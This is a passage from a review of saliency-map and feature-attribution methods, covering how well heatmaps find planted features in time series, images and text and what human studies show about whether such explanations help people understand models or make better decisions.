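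The methods usually found the right moments, but when only one measurement mattered, they gave high scores to nearly all 50 measurements at that moment. On one dataset, the plain gradient on a temporal convolutional network scored 0.331 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions. It first masks each moment and records how much the heatmap changes. It then does the same for each measurement, but only at the moments that mattered, and multiplies the two results. This raised the gradient's score to 0.399, still low. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), changed how the networks were trained and reported better results overall, though transformers remained the hardest to interpret.

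Ismail and colleagues compared images with sequences directly by giving the same grids to an image network, which treated the 2,500 numbers as pixels. Its heatmaps picked out the planted cells, while those of the temporal network highlighted whole moments. The data and the planted signal were identical, so the difference came from how the networks processed the grid. They showed this with example maps and the distribution of gradients rather than a full set of scores.

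This failure matters less for text. A sentence is also a grid, with one token at each position and hundreds of embedding numbers per token, but a reader only needs to know which token matters, and these methods did well at finding the right position.

### Patches, words and relations

Bright patches and planted words differ in how easy they are to find. The patches that Casper and colleagues used cover about 8% of the picture, and a map that highlights only part of one can still lead a viewer to it. A planted token may be one of 20 in a short review or one of 200 in a long one, and a ranking either puts it at the top or doesn't. But an artificial token is an unusually clean target because it has no other role in the model's training data, so its embedding can come to signal only the label. The word "the" in a beer review is a more realistic target because it is common and looks unimportant.

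Another weakness of patches as targets is that they differ from their surroundings, so a heatmap may highlight them whether or not the model uses them. Adebayo and colleagues found this with hospital tags on X-rays. It may explain why all three methods in M4's raw scores found the painted patches almost perfectly. A good control is to compute the same heatmap for a model trained on data where the feature is present but unrelated to the label. Bastings and colleagues had a second model for comparison but used it only to check accuracy.

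None of these tests covers abstract language tasks well. Bastings and colleagues left out shortcuts based on grammar or on the overlap between two sentences because they doubted that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. The tests therefore include only rules that a heatmap could reveal in principle. A method that misses "Bumfuzzle" is unlikely to explain how a model handles negation, and even one that finds it may fail to.

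For instance, a planted rule could label a pair of sentences "positive" if the same marker word occurs in both and "negative" if the markers differ. A heatmap that highlighted the two markers would have perfect precision in every case, but it would look the same for both labels, and a reader would still have to work out that the model was comparing the words.

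## What people learn from heatmaps over images, words and signals

Only experiments with people can show whether a reader learns anything from a heatmap. Some measure which explanation people prefer. Others measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output, or whether people make better decisions when a model advises them. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people judged from photographs whether meals were high in fat. Explanations that used similar examples made people better at noticing the model's mistakes, but people preferred and trusted explanations that stated rules.

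### Preferences across four types of data

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) compared which explanations people preferred for model predictions on small photographs, tweets, one-second recordings of spoken words and heartbeat traces. Crowd workers saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and picked the better explanation. In total, 455 people made 4,970 valid comparisons.

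Most of the explanations highlighted parts of the input. One of these methods, Anchor, looks for a few features that are enough to fix the prediction. The exception was a method that showed similar training examples, chosen because they produced similar activations in the network's last convolutional layer. The table shows how often people chose each explanation when it was one of the two on offer:

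| Explanation | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | | |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Gradient saliency map | 39.4% | | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | | |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

People preferred a highlighting method to being shown similar examples only for text. This seems to contradict the argument that heatmaps suit images better because image features are tangible. But the reasons Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest for this result concern the examples as much as the heatmaps. The examples for a photograph usually showed the same kind of object at a similar size and angle, and those for a recording often matched even its background noise. The examples for a tweet, however, could look unrelated to it.

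LIME also had advantages on text. Text is already divided into words, whereas software must first divide a picture into superpixels, and the result depends on the software. LIME's colours usually matched the sentiment people expected, and its display showed the words and probabilities clearly, so some of its success may come from the design of the display.

Heartbeat traces are hard for most people to interpret. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers asked whether they agreed with the model's prediction, but for heartbeats the researchers also had to give them the correct label. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted a flat stretch of the trace instead of a spike, which means little to someone without medical training. People can see that two traces have the same shape without that training, which may be why similar examples did so well.

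The percentages are not directly comparable between columns. Every comparison has one winner, so the rates in each column average 50%, and one very popular explanation lowers the rates of all the others. About a fifth of LIME's image comparisons were against similar examples, and it presumably lost around nine in ten of those. Without them, its rate would be about 57% on images and about 77% on text. LIME still did better on text, but the remaining comparisons there were only with SHAP and Anchor.

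Jeyakumar and colleagues did not try gradient saliency maps or Grad-CAM++ on text, because adapting them was difficult and a poor adaptation would have misrepresented them. Their study therefore doesn't show whether people would like these image methods on text. They also used short tweets to keep participants engaged, so LIME's popularity may not extend to long articles.

People may also reject a heatmap because it is faithful. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by the surrounding sky, a faithful map highlights the sky, but people would rather see the aeroplane highlighted. Jeyakumar and colleagues call this an ironic downside of highlighting what the model uses.

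### Predicting what an image classifier will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested simulatability on photographs. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar training pictures:

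- six in which the network had correctly found the animal
- three in which it had missed the animal
- three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there

Half of the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps of these 12 pictures. Nobody saw a heatmap of the new picture, so the heatmaps couldn't reveal the answer.

Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't see them (p = 0.045). Over 14 pictures, that is less than one extra correct answer. The heatmaps did not make people more confident.

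Even the better score was low compared with the 71% that participants would have scored by answering "yes" every time. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, correctly in six and wrongly in four. Participants didn't know this and tended to expect the network to be right. They were 79% accurate when the network correctly found the animal, 47% when it gave a false alarm and 37% when it missed the animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that heatmaps are of little use for misses, because the network has found hardly any evidence for the map to highlight. The map also can't show which absent feature would have changed the result.

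The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may distract people from properties like lighting and contrast, which can affect the network but don't belong to any one region. A person could therefore correctly learn that the network uses legs but become less likely to suspect that the background affects it.

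A larger study suggests that the benefit depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested 1,150 people on three uses of image attributions: finding a bias, working out how a model solves a task that is too hard for untrained people, and understanding a model's failures. The benefit varied widely among the three. On the project's web page, *Meta predictor*, they doubt that making the maps more faithful or less visually complex will help much. They recommend methods that show people what the model detected in a region as well as which regions influenced its output.

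### Predicting models of text and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability on text and tables. One of their models classified the sentiment of film-review excerpts, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of their two tests worked as follows:

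1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the output for the same new inputs again.

In the other test, participants saw an input with the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

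In both tests, Hase and Bansal made sure the model was wrong as often as it was right, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the correct label. But no group repeated the tests without explanations, so practice may account for part of any improvement.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% interval in brackets. Before seeing explanations, participants were 62.7% accurate on reviews and 70.7% accurate on the income data.

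| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Most similar learned case | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

LIME on the income data is the only statistically significant result in the table. This is weak evidence that LIME helps people with tabular data but not with text. LIME's two results differ by 10.3 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if we treat them as independent, so there may be no difference at all. Some combinations of explanation and dataset had only about three complete tests. Hase and Bansal also analysed the same answers by type of test, which makes 20 comparisons in all, and we would expect about one of those to be significant by chance.

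One example from the study shows how word scores can fail to help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME gave five words of the original review scores with absolute values below 0.04, and the constant term in its linear model was 0.91. Three of the five words had changed, but their scores gave no sign that the prediction would flip. After seeing one of the explanations, only 7 of 13 participants answered correctly.

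Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME averaged 4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for the income data. But people who rated an explanation higher were not detectably better at predicting the model's output. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combined explanation also got some of the highest ratings without clearly improving predictions. Preferences like those Jeyakumar and colleagues measured are therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps people predict a model's output.

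### Guessing from highlighted phrases

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested their text version of Grad-CAM on people, along with eight other ways of selecting words or phrases, two of which were random. For product reviews, 367 crowd workers took part. For abstracts of scientific papers, the participants were 121 graduates and postgraduate students. They did three tasks:

- Guess the predicted class: participants saw only the three fragments that most supported a confident prediction.
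- Choose the better model: participants saw the same text with highlights from a good classifier and a worse one.
- Guess the true class: participants saw fragments for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the predicted class and its probability, but not the full text.

A confident correct answer scored 1 and a confident wrong answer scored −1, with half as much for unsure answers. These are some of the average scores, for reviews and then abstracts:

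| Fragments selected by | Guess the predicted class | Choose the better model | Guess the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, words | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Chance, phrases | 0.12 / 0.29 | 0.02 / −0.12 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME, words | 0.69 / 0.70 | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.13 / 0.26 | 0.00 / −0.03 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | 0.26 / 0.44 | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
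| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

LIME and Grad-CAM-Text did very well at the first task, but people can easily pass it without understanding the model, because a fragment such as "excellent" reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing people on new inputs. A high score on the first task mainly shows that the selected words look typical of the predicted class, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility.

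When participants had to choose the better review classifier, no method helped them significantly more than random highlighting. Crowd workers in the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did better, but the flawed classifier there relied on obviously irrelevant words like "Posting". The weaker review classifier was undertrained, which doesn't produce such obvious clues.

Scores in the third task averaged near zero, but for reviews, every method scored about 0.5 to 0.6 when the model was right and between −0.4 and −0.55 when it was wrong. Even random words produced this pattern, so participants were probably following the model's prediction whatever the fragments contained.

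Phrases usually worked better than single words for relevance propagation, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing its highlighted words in context. But the extra text may have helped whichever method selected it. On abstracts, switching from words to phrases raised the score on the first task by 0.18 for relevance propagation and by 0.22 for the random baseline.

### Misreading the colours

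People can also misread a heatmap before they draw any conclusion about the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 coloured sentences from reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random, so any pattern in the ratings that the colours didn't explain had to come from how people read the heatmaps.

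Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people understood the basic idea. But other factors also changed the ratings significantly. Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured background. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also seemed more important, which suggests that people mixed their own judgement with the model's. Words seemed less important in longer sentences, and ratings rose gradually during the experiment.

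Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores on English reviews. Word length distorted the ratings in both repeats. The other effects were less consistent; sentiment, for example, had a significant effect only in the original study.

The last study also tested two remedies. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, since every bar has the same width. Adjusting the colours to compensate for expected errors stopped the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither remedy removed most of the other biases.

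Jacovi and colleagues confirmed the word-length effect on Wikipedia sentences and measured whether neighbouring words make a word seem more or less important to readers. In the experiment with random colours, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the effect within a phrase came from the word on the right instead of the left. Which neighbour changes a reader's judgement, and in which direction, therefore depends on the scores.

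This adds another difficulty to phrases such as "not bad", because readers may misjudge both words' scores when the colours influence each other.

Neither group tested image heatmaps, so it's unclear whether people misread those in the same way. A large region has more coloured area than a small one with the same score, which could produce a similar effect. To test this, researchers would first have to decide which region people should rate, because a picture has no fixed units like words.

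Scores can also be described in sentences instead of shown in colour, as Rossberg and colleagues did with SHAP scores for tables. They compared sentences about different features but didn't compare any with a heatmap, so their results don't show whether people read sentences or heatmaps more accurately. For a long article or a photograph, sentences would have to leave out most of the scores.

### Decisions with and without explanations

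In practice, people often use a model's output as advice for a decision of their own. Schemmer and colleagues combined nine articles on such decisions, counting each experimental group that received advice as a study, which gave 44 studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, later combined 27 articles. Both measured effects as the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the spread between individuals:

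| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Schemmer and colleagues** | | |
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| The same, text only | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| The same, tables only | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Explained advice against predictions alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| **Haag** | | |
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

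Model predictions shown with explanations helped people far more on text than on tabular data, a statistically significant difference. But these figures compare people who had a model's help with people who had none, so they include the benefit of the prediction itself. In the nine articles, adding explanations to predictions gave no significant further benefit. The larger benefit on text is therefore not evidence that word heatmaps work.

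Only one of the nine articles used text to compare explained advice with predictions alone. Its participants decided whether online comments were toxic, and the effects of three kinds of highlighting were −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01. In another article, people working alone correctly judged the sentiment of 82% of beer reviews. This rose to 89% when they saw the model's prediction and its confidence. It was 88% with LIME's highlights, so highlighting words did not improve accuracy further.

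The choice of tasks may also explain much of the difference between text and tables. The results for tables come from only two articles, and most concern predictions about criminal defendants, which are difficult for both people and models. On a table about income, advice with explanations raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. On the toxic comments, people given such advice were slightly less accurate than people given no advice. Advice mostly helps when the model is better at the task than the person, whatever the type of data.

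Schemmer and colleagues found only two articles about images, too few to analyse separately. Neither tested a heatmap. The study of meals used rules and examples as explanations, and the study of dog breeds used the model's certainty as the "explanation".

Explanations can also make people trust advice too much. In the article that included beer reviews, people who saw explanations were more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the study of toxic comments, highlighting words reduced false alarms but made people miss more toxic comments, perhaps because they paid less attention to the unhighlighted words.

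Haag's larger analysis found a significant but tiny benefit over predictions alone, with an effect of 0.09. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, that is about one more correct decision in 100. The effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant when Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, which was not significantly different from the effects of examples or counterfactuals.

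Haag tested whether the benefit depended on the type of explanation or the risk of bias, but not whether it depended on the type of data. So neither analysis compares the value that explanations add to predictions on images and on text.
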